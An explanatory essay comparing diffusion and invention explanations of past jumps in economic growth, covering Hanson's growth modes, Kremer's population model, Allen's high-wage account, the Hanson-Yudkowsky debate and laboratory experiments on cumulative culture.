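For example, if α is 5 and β is 1, a group needs about 83 learners to stop the skill from declining. If better teaching reduces α to 4, it needs only about 31. Harder skills lose more in copying, so α rises as the skill improves, until the average change is zero. A larger network therefore raises the level at which skills settle, but growth continues only if the network keeps growing or copying keeps getting better.

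This model includes invention as well as sharing. Its innovations are the lucky deviations, in which a learner does better than the person they copied, and a larger N produces more of them. If β were zero, these would never happen, and skills would decline however many people were learning. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a study of Pacific islands, which found that islands with larger populations and more contact with other islands had more tools and more complex ones. The effect of population fits either explanation of growth, because more people means both more learners and more lucky deviations. The effect of contact is better evidence for sharing, and laboratory experiments can separate sharing from invention more cleanly.

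### Communication technologies without a jump

Muthukrishna and Henrich expect literacy, radio, television and the internet to have brought an unprecedented rate of innovation and adoption, and they think this has happened. They cite data from 166 countries showing that people have adopted new technologies faster and faster over the last 200 years, and an exponential rise in surgical patents and publications over 30 years. Economic growth is a harder test of the case for sharing, because if better sharing caused the past jumps in growth, we would expect at least some of the other major improvements in communication to have caused one too.

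Writing did not start a new growth mode. In Hanson's fits, a single farming mode with a doubling time of about 900 years lasts from before the first writing until the rise of industry. Alphabets and paper both appeared and spread during that period.

Printing is a less clear case. Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450, three centuries before fast growth. In 1750 world product was doubling about once a century, much faster than the average for the farming era, so printing may have contributed to a gradual acceleration. But ocean trade and the exchange of crops with the Americas began in the same period. China also had printed books long before Europe, and used them to spread farming methods. According to Baker, the Song dynasty (960–1276) appointed "master farmers" to teach people about new tools, fertilizers and irrigation, and landowners received 3,000 copies of a government farming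 manual in 1273.

Song China is an especially awkward case for Hanson, because its master farmers resemble his networks of farmers. The master farmers, along with better rice and migration to the south, may have helped the economy to grow for a time. The population grew from between 50 and 60 million to between 110 and 120 million during the tenth and eleventh centuries, and iron production rose from 19,000 tonnes a year under the preceding Tang dynasty to 113,000. Baker thinks that China could conceivably have had its own industrial revolution. Instead, growth slowed, as we would expect after a level effect. Hanson could answer that Chinese officials passed instructions down, whereas British farmers compared results with one another. That difference is real, but it means that the quality of the experiments mattered as well as how fast news of them spread.

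The telegraph's effect on growth is hard to judge from world totals, because growth was already rising when it spread in the middle of the nineteenth century. The record of the leading economy, the United States, is clearer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows that American income per person has grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1870, despite large swings during the Great Depression and the Second World War. The telephone, radio, television and the internet all arrived in that period, and none of them produced a lasting rise in the growth rate. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had expected technology to speed up growth dramatically, but Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes him conceding in 2024 that productivity growth, as traditionally measured, had slowed since the internet revolution of the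 1990s.

Steady growth doesn't prove that these technologies had no effect, because growth might have fallen without them if ideas were getting harder to find. In Rossi-Hansberg's (2007) model, better communication permanently raises growth because it lets larger organisations use labour and knowledge more efficiently. Communication may have raised growth in this way while something else lowered it. But an effect that another change could cancel would be far smaller than a 60-fold jump.

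### Messages and working practice

A defender of Hanson's account could reply that most of these technologies spread messages, whereas growth depends on the spread of working practice. Farmers can hear about a new plough on the radio without ever using one. We should be suspicious of this reply if it is made only to exclude cases that don't fit the account.

Independent evidence supports it, however. In *Diffusion By Learning*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson discusses a study which found that the adoption of hybrid corn was consistent with farmers waiting for enough evidence from earlier users, and that simple contagion was probably not the only cause. Hanson saw the same caution when companies considered prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Few people believed that the markets worked until they had seen one work in a situation close to their own, and a media story about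 a distant success had little effect. These observations explain why a seed would spread better than a description of one, since a farmer can try the seed on a small plot, but they are not about jumps in world growth.

The distinction is hard to apply consistently. The journals in Hanson's account of industry also carried messages. He can say that they worked because a specialist knows how to turn a report into practice, but telephones and email connect specialists much faster than journals did. Software is even harder to fit into his account, because someone who downloads a program gets a working innovation without learning how to write it, just as a farmer gets the breeder's work in a seed. Programs are also easy to copy and depend little on local soil or weather, so by Hanson's own criteria the internet should be one of the best channels in history for spreading innovations.

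The reply also fails if we measure practice directly, by how quickly people start using new technologies. Muthukrishna and Henrich themselves give evidence that adoption has become faster over the last two centuries, yet American growth has stayed at about 2% for most of that time. The distinction between messages and practice is principled, but it doesn't support the claim that better sharing reliably brings faster growth.

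A better defence is that innovations already spread fast enough by 1870 that slow sharing no longer held back the leading economies. In the model where inventors build on average technology, speeding up an already fast spread adds almost nothing to growth. Sharing could then have caused the earlier jumps even though the telephone and the internet caused none. But this would undermine Hanson's advice in *A History Of Foom* to look for the source of the next jump in still better ways to share innovations.

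It is also unclear whether sharing caused the jump to industry. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to collect 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia, with the date and place of each, and fits a model of invention and adoption to 63 countries between 1500 and 1999. By 1900, barriers to adopting foreign technology explained nearly nine tenths of the variation in output per person between countries. But in the model, Britain and later the United States rose mainly because their own research was so productive, rather than because they had unusually easy access to foreign ideas.

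On these estimates, diffusion explains which countries shared in industrial growth much better than it explains why Britain led it. But the model includes only barriers between countries. If British farmers and engineers invented more because they exchanged results with one another, this would appear in the model as high research productivity in Britain. Hanson's claim about expert networks could therefore still be right, and testing it requires evidence of who learned what from whom within Britain.

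## The case that each jump came from faster invention

More people, better methods and stronger rewards could each have sped up invention, but each would have produced a different pattern of growth. If numbers mattered most, growth should have risen gradually with population. If methods mattered most, growth should have jumped after events such as the invention of writing or the rise of science. If rewards mattered most, growth should have jumped first in the places where an invention saved its users the most money.

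### More people, more ideas

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) contains the best-known model linking population to invention. It starts from the fact that ideas are non-rival, so one farmer's use of a plough design doesn't stop anyone else from using it. A design takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

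Let P be population, A technology and m the share of income that goes to land, which is about a third in a farming economy. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A·P^(1−m)

Output per person is then A/P^m, so it falls as more people share the land. Kremer follows Malthus in assuming that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Population therefore settles where A/P^m equals that level, which makes P proportional to A^(1/m). If m is a third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people at the same income per person.

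For invention, Kremer uses the simplest idea production function and counts everyone as a potential inventor, so technology grows at the rate δP. Putting the two halves together gives

growth rate of P = (δ/m)·P

A larger population therefore grows faster in percentage terms, so the model predicts accelerating growth. Kremer fitted this relationship to population estimates from one million BC to 1990, and found growth of about 0.52% a year for every billion people alive. On that basis, a population of 100 million takes about 950 years to double, 480 to double again and 240 to double a third time. In Kremer's data, the world had 100 million people in 500 BC, 200 million in AD 600, 425 million in 1500 and 900 million in 1800. The three doublings took roughly 1,100, 900 and 300 years.

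This is a good fit for such a simple model, though Garfinkel's doubts about the early figures apply to it. The figures also vary more than the line does. They show population growing by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC, a rate it did not reach again until after AD 1000, when there were several times as many people. Kremer attributes some of the later deviations to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests.

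The loop can also accelerate growth when ideas get harder to find. If technology grows at δP^λ/A^β, population grows at a rate proportional to P^(λ − mβ), so growth accelerates as long as λ is greater than mβ. Kremer combined the historical pattern with modern growth rates to get a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, which makes the exponent exactly 1. With these values, each new idea is harder to find than the last, but the additional people more than make up for it.

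A λ above 1 means that each inventor becomes more productive as the population grows. Kremer cites the economist Simon Kuznets, who attributed this to closer intellectual contact and more specialization. But closer contact spreads ideas, so some of what the model counts as the effect of more minds may come from better diffusion.

### The isolated regions

Kremer's most original evidence comes from comparing isolated regions, and does not depend on the timing of world population growth. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another almost completely. If all four started with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the largest had the most inventors and should have had the most advanced technology when Columbus arrived in the Americas.

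The Old World, the largest region, had the most advanced technology, and the next three regions also ranked in order of size. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers, and Tasmania had neither of those tools. Flinders Island, near Tasmania, was smaller still, at about 680 square kilometres, and its last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology had nothing to do with size, the chance of all five falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

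Kremer also used the model to predict population densities, after choosing the productivity of inventors to match the Old World.

| Region | Land, million km² | Estimated people per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model is close for the two smaller regions, but its estimate for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. Matching the Old World also requires assuming that inventors were about six times as productive as the fit to world population implies. Kremer suggests several reasons for these mismatches, including poor data and the assumption that ideas spread instantly within each region. Davidson adds that Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain some of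 the ranking without any effect of population.

Even if the ranking does reflect population, it doesn't separate invention from spread. The floods changed how many people could learn from one another without changing the number of people in the world, and a region's size only helped if ideas could cross it. In Kremer's account, Britain fell behind after the sea cut it off from the continent around 5500 BC, and it gained farming and then metalworking only when immigrants brought them. The evidence therefore supports the combined claim that technology grows faster when more people are in contact.

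Like Roodman's model, Kremer's has no term for spread, so we can't use it to determine whether faster spread caused a particular jump. Kremer says technology can take any amount of time to travel between countries, as long as it eventually arrives. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use ideas from everywhere, few of which are Belgian. Ignoring the delay is reasonable for fire or iron tools over tens of thousands of years, and Kremer left slow diffusion to future research.

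### Richer people, fewer children

Davidson reviews several models of this type and summarizes their feedback loop as more ideas, more output, more people and then more ideas again. The loop accelerates because there are increasing returns to the things that output can buy. If a country doubles its workers and equipment, it can run a second copy of every farm and workshop, so output doubles. If its technology also becomes twice as good, each copy produces twice as much, and output quadruples. Higher output makes possible more of all three, so growth gets faster with each round of the loop.

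The loop depends on higher output leading to a larger population, and from about 1880 this stopped happening in the richest countries. As incomes rose, parents had fewer children and spent more on each, a change economists call the demographic transition. Kremer explains how the loop itself could have caused it. A population can grow only so fast, however well fed it is. Once technology improves faster than that, people become richer as well as more numerous, and richer people eventually choose smaller families.

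Ideas still raised output after the transition, but more output no longer meant more inventors. In these models, equipment and technology alone do not give increasing returns, at least with realistic estimates of how much harder ideas become to find. Growth should therefore have stopped accelerating, and Davidson points out that this fits the steady growth of the leading economies since about 1900. Acceleration ended later for the world as a whole. In Kremer's figures, population growth peaked at 2.0% a year in the 1960s and fell to 1.8% in the 1980s, compared with the roughly 2.3% that his fitted line implies for that decade.

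The theory succeeds here because it can explain why growth stopped accelerating by a change in family size, without any change in how people invent. This also explains why writers on AI take the loop seriously. If AI systems could do inventors' work, more output could again lead to more inventors.

The theory explains sudden jumps less well. A gradually growing population should speed up growth gradually, so something other than the number of people must explain the sudden part of a jump. Kremer tested for a break at 1800 and found one in some versions of the test but not in others. If there was a break, he thought people may have become better at research, or a group of related inventions may have come together. Davidson concludes that the loop probably played an important role, but major structural changes also happened around the Industrial Revolution.

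### Better ways of inventing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, proposed a candidate for that missing cause in a 2008 blog exchange with Hanson, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He distinguishes improvements to a product from improvements to the process that makes those improvements. Natural selection works the same way after it produces a faster wolf, but sexual reproduction changed the process itself by letting selection combine useful genes from two parents.

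According to Yudkowsky, the human brain makes the improvements in human history, but it has hardly changed itself since the first farmers. Writing and science improved how people use their brains, though only slightly compared with the difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee's. Such changes are rare, and after each one history "enters a new epoch and everything proceeds faster from there". Yudkowsky's main concern was an AI that could redesign its own thinking, so that innovation would no longer depend on a mind that stays the same.

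Hanson replied in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008) by turning this into predictions. If the depth of a change determines its effect, the arrival of human culture should have caused by far the largest jump in growth, writing and science should have caused smaller ones, and nothing else should come close. Hanson thought the record looked different:

- The jumps that came with humans, farming and industry were of similar size.
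- Writing did not cause farming. Few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers.
- Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before, and was not particularly useful by itself.

The argument about writing is the strongest, and it would have been stronger if Hanson had recognized that writing came thousands of years after farming, rather than at roughly the same time. The argument about science is good against the view that a scientific outlook was enough, but weaker against the view that science mattered once people had better instruments or enough colleagues to check their results.

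The comparison of sizes is the least reliable, because the growth rate for hunters is so uncertain and no economy existed before humans to compare it with.

Hanson's explanations in this post are also only partly about sharing. He suggested, as he did later, that industry depended on networks of specialists. But he thought farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He called this a scale effect, and it seems closer to Kremer's explanation than to the seed trade in Hanson's later account.

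Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had read too much into his view. It had not occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation. When he did consider it, he described how people learned to sow seeds, their numbers rose perhaps a hundredfold, and tax collectors took the surplus to support cities, where specialists invented writing. In this account, farming sped up invention mainly because there were more people to invent things, so his explanation of the farming jump is close to Kremer's.

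Yudkowsky also objected to using growth as a measure. A new kind of wolf might be 20% better at hunting but need 10% more food, and then the same supply of prey would support fewer wolves. Similarly, a better weapon may reduce the population. He wanted to measure how fast useful designs improve, which may have little to do with the number of wolves or people. He also denied that only changes to the process itself can have large effects, since an ordinary invention may make many others possible.

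These answers defend the theory but leave it explaining less. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change in the process of invention to speed up growth if past changes of this kind do not line up with past speed-ups. A commenter on LessWrong's rerun of the exchange suggested that the effects take time, because a better way of inventing has to produce inventions before output can rise. A delay of decades is plausible, but if we allow delays of thousands of years, almost any change could have caused almost any jump. By the end of this part of the debate, Hanson accepted that changes to the process may have larger effects on average, and Yudkowsky accepted that they explain only part of the record. The position they shared is too weak to explain why growth jumped when it did.

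Yudkowsky also disagrees with Kremer about how much the number of people matters. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) argues that science gains very little from additional scientists. One of his examples is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and an internet team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. The team played much better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky concedes that the example is weaker than it looks, because Kasparov was reading the team's discussions.

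If additional researchers help so little, λ is far below Kremer's 1.2. With his other values, a λ of 0.2 would make the exponent λ − mβ zero, and population would grow at a constant rate however large it became. But modern research is a poor guide to ancient farming. Yudkowsky mostly blames scientific institutions, which ancient farmers did not have, and thousands of farmers trying things on their own land may duplicate less of one another's work than thousands of scientists in one field. He also blames the slowness of speech, since members of the chess team could not copy their analysis directly into one another's minds. Slow speech limits how fast ideas spread, so even here the effect of having more minds is hard to separate from the effect of contact between them.

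### High wages and cheap coal

According to the economic historian Robert Allen, whose account Garfinkel summarized in the discussion of his own essay, Britain invented industrial machines because they were profitable there. People need not have become more inventive for this explanation to hold.

As trade networks expanded in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, England's textile industry boomed and its wages became unusually high. England also had plenty of coal near the surface, which people were already burning in place of wood. A machine that burned coal to save labour was therefore worth more in England than almost anywhere else.

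A machine that costs £30 a year, including fuel, and does the work of two labourers saves its owner £10 a year if each labourer earns £20, but loses £6 if each earns £12. An inventor in a low-wage country could therefore think of the same machine and be right to drop the idea. Wages would usually be too low in a Malthusian economy, where population growth keeps them near subsistence, so people may have had little reason to look for labour-saving machines during most of history.

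Allen thinks the process then sustained itself, because machines made workers more productive, higher productivity raised wages, and higher wages made it worth inventing the next machine. In the idea production function, a stronger reward for invention raises research effort R, even if the population stays the same. That increase could have been large, because organised research played almost no part in earlier growth.

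Unlike Kremer's model, Allen's explanation accounts for why industry began in a small country rather than in China, which had far more potential inventors. It also predicts that other countries would not adopt the machines until their own wages rose or the machines became cheaper to run. But the price difference that rewards inventors also rewards anyone who buys the machine, so high wages speed up diffusion as well as invention. Allen's first step, the growth of trade, fits Hanson's explanation at least as well as it fits Allen's.

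Timing is another difficulty for Allen's argument. Coal made little difference to the economy as a whole until the nineteenth century, but growth had been rising since about 1500. Christiano replied to Garfinkel that if earlier conditions had already caused a large acceleration, those conditions are mostly what we need to explain. Garfinkel attributes the earlier rise largely to trade and to crops from the Americas. Allen's argument therefore best explains why growth continued and sped up after 1800. It was not meant to explain the start of farming, when there were no wages to save.

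### Land and crops in the farming era

All the models in which inventions allow the population to grow assume that new ideas drove growth under farming. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel suspects that Kremer's model overstates the role of new ideas, though he describes his reading on the history of agriculture as shallow. He thinks farming economies in general, like China's, grew mainly by farming new land, adopting crops from elsewhere and using more draft animals. Chinese farmers, for example, drained marshes for rice and cut terraces into hillsides. Farmers also improved their techniques, but gradually. The historian Joel Mokyr likewise holds that technology was not a major source of growth before the Industrial Revolution.

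The difference matters because clearing land does not make growth accelerate. If twice as many people farm twice as much land of the same quality, output doubles without any invention. A population can grow this way for centuries, but ten million people who clear land at the same rate per person as one million grow no faster in percentage terms, and both populations slow down when the good land runs out. If most growth under farming came from clearing land, the link between population size and growth rate, on which Kremer's acceleration depends, was weak for most of that era.

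Kremer's results give Garfinkel some support. In one version of his test, population grew faster before 200 BC than its size alone would predict, and Kremer suggested that settling new land might be part of the reason.

A supporter of Kremer's model can answer that clearing land takes ideas too. A marsh is worthless to a rice farmer who doesn't know how to drain it, and cleared forest is worth much less to people who can't farm. In Kremer's figures, the Old World had about 160 times as many people per square kilometre in 1500 as in 10,000 BC. Hunters could not have reached that density however much forest they cut down. New crops also fit the model, because they feed more people, some of whom invent things.

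This is a good defence of the claim that growth under farming required ideas, but a weaker one of the claim that people were producing them faster and faster. Kremer's A rises whenever the same territory supports more people, whatever the reason. When Chinese farmers first planted maize on hills too dry for rice, A rose in China, although people in the Americas had bred the plant thousands of years earlier.

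## What experiments and simulations show about copying and inventing

We can rarely observe invention and spread separately in history, but researchers can change one without changing the other in simulations and laboratory games. Most of this work is about cumulative culture, in which people keep improving what they learn from others until they have techniques that nobody could have invented alone. It is therefore most relevant to the first of Hanson's three transitions, the rise of humans.

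### A simulation in which loss matters most

The biologists Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a group's whole stock of techniques without following individual people. Each run starts with two simple techniques and continues for 5,000 events, which are of four types:

- Novel invention adds a technique from scratch, out of a fixed set of ten.
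- Combination joins two existing techniques into a new one.
- Modification produces a new version of an existing technique.
- Loss removes a technique, usually one of the less useful ones.

This model uses the loss rate to represent how accurately people copy techniques, because badly copied techniques tend to disappear. It doesn't simulate the copying itself. Small improvements in copying can make a technique last much longer. For example, suppose a group loses a technique if none of the ten children in a generation learns it. If each child has a 30% chance of learning it, the technique lasts about 35 generations on average. If each has a 40% chance, it lasts about 165.

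Lewis and Laland combined the number, complexity and usefulness of a group's techniques into one score. The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in this score, the combination rate 30% and the modification rate 10%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the rates were not independent. Novel invention had no significant effect. Techniques accumulated only if losses made up no more than half of all events, and they accumulated much faster at 40% than at 50%.

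Some of this follows from simple arithmetic. At a loss rate of 50%, losses balance gains, as when ℓ equals c in the equation for techniques that people forget. The probabilities of the four events also add up to 1, so a lower loss rate means more innovation. To address this, Lewis and Laland ran further simulations in which the rates varied independently. The four strongest effects all still involved the loss rate, alone or together with another rate.

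The result for novel invention depends more heavily on the design, because a group can invent only ten techniques from scratch, and once it has them all, more novel invention adds nothing. Raising the limit to 20 gave similar results but didn't remove the constraint. Two examples with the same fidelity, a loss rate of 40%, show how much the type of innovation matters. The number of techniques levelled off when combination and modification together made up 30% of events, but grew exponentially when they made up 50%.

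The simulation suggests that inventing from scratch matters little once people can build on what they have, which they can't do if they keep forgetting it. It doesn't suggest that producing innovations is unimportant, because combining existing parts, such as a blade and a handle, also produces an innovation.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a similar threshold in a simulation where brain size and learning evolve together. If most individuals started out learning from others, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded 0.85, where 1 is perfect copying. If most started out learning alone, the threshold was close to 1. The simulation was designed to put social learners at a disadvantage, so the true threshold may be lower.

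### Baskets that improved without faithful copying

Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, used real objects to test the need for faithful copying. They gave 190 people string, newspaper, skewers and other materials, and asked each to build a basket in five minutes that would carry as much rice as possible. Most participants worked in chains of six and learned from earlier members either by seeing finished baskets and hearing how much rice they had carried, by watching other people build, or by receiving spoken advice. Ten more people worked alone and built six baskets each.

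| How people learned | Last basket carried more than the first | Baskets that broke, excluding first attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, by practice | 10 of 10 people | 15 of 50 |
| From finished baskets | 8 of 10 chains | 14 of 50 |
| By watching | 8 of 10 chains | 10 of 50 |
| From teachers | 7 of 10 chains | 1 of 50 |

The amount of rice increased in all four conditions, with no significant difference between them. People who saw only finished baskets copied the materials less faithfully than the others, yet their baskets improved just as much. But taught builders made much sturdier baskets and six of the ten best final ones.

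The people who worked alone make this result harder to interpret. If one person can do as well in six attempts as a chain of six people, the task does not need cumulative culture. Zwirner and Thornton reply that the first human tools were probably also simple enough for one person to invent. That is reasonable, but the experiment therefore can't show whether people need faithful copying for harder tools.

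A simulation by Nakata and Takezawa (2023), in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, suggests that teaching helps when learners have few attempts and can hurt when they have many. The simulated learners look for routes through a network to six goals, and the most distant goals bring the largest rewards. Each generation divides a fixed number of attempts between following a teacher's route and exploring. With only 10 or 100 attempts, groups did better when they spent a larger share on teaching. With 400 there was no clear relationship. With 5,000, more teaching made groups do worse, and learners who spent over 70% of their attempts being taught did worse than learners with no teacher. Making paper planes and baskets is probably like the case with 5,000 attempts, because people can find good designs for themselves in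 the time available.

Groups also rarely accumulated anything when teaching was completely faithful, with teachers always showing the best route they knew. Nakata and Takezawa suspect that a teacher who strays a little from that route gives pupils more places to explore from.

Charbonneau (2015), in *All innovations are equal, but some more than others*, objects more generally to the emphasis on fidelity. Faithful copying keeps a culture from losing techniques, but something else must improve them. Most human techniques are recipes whose stages contain smaller stages, and Charbonneau thinks other animals may lack cumulative culture because they can't modify such recipes, even if they can copy them. A toolmaker might strike a stone harder, for example, or might add a new stage of shaping the stone before striking off blades. A group that can make only the first kind of change may get stuck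 however well it copies. This is an argument about what to study, not an experimental result, but it identifies a real gap in Lewis and Laland's simulation, where groups can modify complicated techniques as easily as simple ones.

### Knowing what is worth trying

The clearest experiment that varies both copying and inventing is in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015). Students had 45 minutes to build a virtual totem pole. They started with six materials, combined them into tools such as axes, and used the tools to cut and decorate logs. Some of the 300 students worked alone, while others could look up what the rest of their group had made and how. Derex and Boyd also simulated bots that tried combinations at random, and allowed each bot as many different attempts as the average person made.

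| Average score | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Bots trying random combinations | 51 | 99 |
| People | 181 | 1,461 |

People working alone did better than bots that shared every discovery. Sharing doubled the bots' score but multiplied the people's by eight. In this game, better invention and better sharing each made the other more valuable, so it makes little sense to credit either one alone for the high score in the bottom right of the table.

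The size of the gain depends partly on how the game awards points. The best totem built by someone working alone took 22 innovations and scored 920 points. The best one built by a group took 54 innovations, about two and a half times as many, but scored 6,526 points, about seven times as many.

The quality of the shared information also mattered. When group members could see one another's tools but not how to make them, their average score fell to 654, and none of them beat the best person working alone. In the groups with full information, 70% equalled or beat that person. Unlike the baskets, these tools were hard to work out how to make from the finished product.

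In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025), Yaman, Tian and Lindström investigated why people invent so much better than bots. They had 1,243 people play a ten-minute version of the totem game online. About half saw pictures of real things, such as stones and branches, and the others saw abstract symbols, but the same combinations worked for everyone. Groups who saw pictures found roughly 70% more different items than groups who saw symbols. The symbol groups did no better than bots, even though they could still reason, remember and copy one another.

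Semantic knowledge is knowledge of what things are like and what they are for, such as that sharp stones cut and plant fibres bind. Players used it to judge which combinations were worth trying. Yaman and colleagues also ran a simulation in which learners built up such knowledge from the successful recipes they had seen. Populations with both semantic knowledge and social learning found about twice as many items as those with only social learning. Each copied recipe was useful in itself and also helped the learner guess what else might work.

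Semantic knowledge makes inventors more productive, which seems to support the production explanation. But people get most of this knowledge from others, so better sharing could raise δ, the productivity of inventors, as well as spread finished innovations. The players' advantage also depended on things in the game behaving as they do in real life. Yaman and colleagues point out that strong expectations could hold people back when the best solution defies common sense.

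People can improve a technique without understanding why it works. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory studies, cites experiments in which solutions improved over successive generations because people copied the successful ones, even though they had no accurate idea why those solutions worked. This is compatible with the totem results, since someone can know that fibres bind without knowing why.

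### When more sharing means less variety

More sharing has mostly helped so far, but in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) found a case where it did harm. In their game, 144 students in groups of six tried to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each player made 72 attempts, mixing three ingredients at a time, and earned more money for better remedies. Certain mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, A and B. The first three steps on each path required only ingredients from that path, but the fourth required the third ingredient from both paths.

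In half of the groups, everyone could see everyone else's remedies after each attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs. For the first 36 attempts, players in these groups could see only their partner's remedies, and then they took turns briefly visiting other pairs.

Ten of the twelve fully connected groups reached the third step of one path, but none reached it on both. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups reached it on both, and all seven then combined the two paths.

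The fully connected groups did better at first because good discoveries reached everyone immediately. In almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery. But this soon put the whole group on the path of whoever had made the first breakthrough. Starting again on the other path would have meant making several poor remedies and earning less money, so players had little reason to do it. On average, these groups stopped improving after only 35 attempts. In the partly connected groups, separate pairs could take different paths before they met. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to take the same path.

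Derex and Boyd designed the game so that success required both paths and players could not easily switch between them. Full connection may be better where switching is easy. In an experiment they cite by Mason and Watts, players searched a map for the best spot and could jump anywhere in one move, and better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd argue that technology is more like their own game because most inventions depend on earlier ones. That seems right, though real inventors have more than two paths and much more time to return to a neglected one.

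The totem experiment also included partly connected groups, in which players saw one other person's work at a time and changed partners every three minutes. All of these players built a totem, compared with 87% in fully connected groups. Their average score was lower (1,275 against 1,461), but not significantly. This supports the claim that people can do without some connections, but not that they invent more without them.

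Simulations suggest that how discoveries spread matters as much as the number of connections. In *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021) simulated a two-path game like the one with the virus in populations of 64 to 324. When each discovery reached all of the discoverer's contacts at once, fully connected populations were 65% slower to combine the paths than partly connected ones, by the study's measure. When discoveries passed to one person at a time, the difference was only 3%, because the slower spread gave both paths time to develop. Larger populations combined the paths sooner, but the networks that combined them fastest were often the slowest to spread the result. Chance also mattered more than the shape of the network.

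Other models show a similar trade-off. In *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), accumulation was greatest when groups were separated to an intermediate degree. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding connections always raised the highest level any technique reached but reduced the number of different techniques. The average benefit to the group was greatest at an intermediate number of connections. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* finds that better-connected groups become more skilled at fewer things.

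Sharing can also weaken the motive to invent, and not only for firms that can wait for a competitor's technology. Copiers do better than inventors if inventors share everything freely, and innovations stop accumulating if everyone ends up copying (*From information free riding to information sharing*, 2025).

### What this means for the growth modes

The evidence supports a limited version of Hanson's explanation for the rise of humans. Faithful copying matters more as techniques become harder to work out from the finished product, but the first simple tools may not have needed much of it. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, a basic form of cumulative culture more plausibly came first and then favoured better teaching. If so, better copying resulted partly from earlier invention and then led to more invention.

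Experiments on living people can't show which ability came first, because every participant can already copy and invent. Comparisons with other species come closer to showing this. In one study that Zwirner and Thornton discuss, children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys tried to solve a three-stage puzzle box. Only the children taught and imitated one another, and only they reached the last stage. But children may also be better at solving puzzles, and nobody tested whether they would have failed without teaching and imitation.

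Derex and Boyd suggest that contact between groups helps to explain the burst of new tools and ornaments in the Upper Palaeolithic, about 45,000 years ago, when materials began to travel long distances. That burst came almost two million years after the start of Hanson's hunting mode, so it is at most evidence about an acceleration within that mode. Living hunter-gatherers provide an example of knowledge divided among many people. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, the BaYaka of Central Africa used 32 medicinal plants in one study, but no individual knew all of them.

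We can learn much less from these studies about farming and industry. The virus game has 16 new ingredients to find, and Nakata and Takezawa's network has six goals. A group that shares or invents better gets through such a list sooner, but its progress must stop at the end. We therefore can't use the games to learn whether a change would have a level effect or a growth effect, and we can't convert an eightfold gain in points over 45 minutes into a change in doubling time. Nakata and Takezawa similarly describe their own model as a study of optimisation rather than open-ended growth.

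The games also leave out most of what the production explanation relies on. The number of players stays the same however much they discover, so the games have no equivalent of Kremer's loop between technology and population. Discoveries in the games also don't raise wages or make further inventions more profitable, as they do in Allen's account of industry.

Copying is also unrealistically easy. A player can copy a recipe in seconds and never forgets it, whereas a farmer has to obtain a new seed, decide whether to trust it and find out whether it grows in local soil. No farming society was close to fully connected, though many copies of one AI system would be closer. The loss of variety in fully connected groups is therefore a weak objection to Hanson's argument about trade routes and journals. Farmers scattered across a continent had little contact with each other, and in the models where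 an intermediate amount of contact is best, people who start with very little benefit from more.

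## What the Industrial Revolution's records show

The jump to industry is the only one for which economists can measure who invented what, how soon other people used it and how much output rose. British and French inventors left thousands of patents, and other records from the period cover wages, output and printed books. The first farmers left no written record of how they bred their wheat.

### Knowing how and knowing why

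Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, has an influential theory of how invention became continuous. He divides useful knowledge into two kinds, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025). Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as smelt iron. Propositional knowledge is knowing the regularities of nature that explain why a technique works. It is broader than science, because it includes observations that nobody can yet explain and theories that later turn out to be wrong.

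Through most of history, people used techniques they did not understand. Medieval Europeans had windmills, heavy ploughs and better water wheels, and craftsmen improved them for a time. But they could not tell which further changes were worth trying, so the improvements ran out. An investor might have funded a perpetual motion machine instead, not knowing that it could not work. Mokyr thinks this changed with the Enlightenment, when scholars began to study how craftsmen worked and craftsmen began to use what scholars found. People then learned more about nature by studying new techniques, and used what they learned to develop others.

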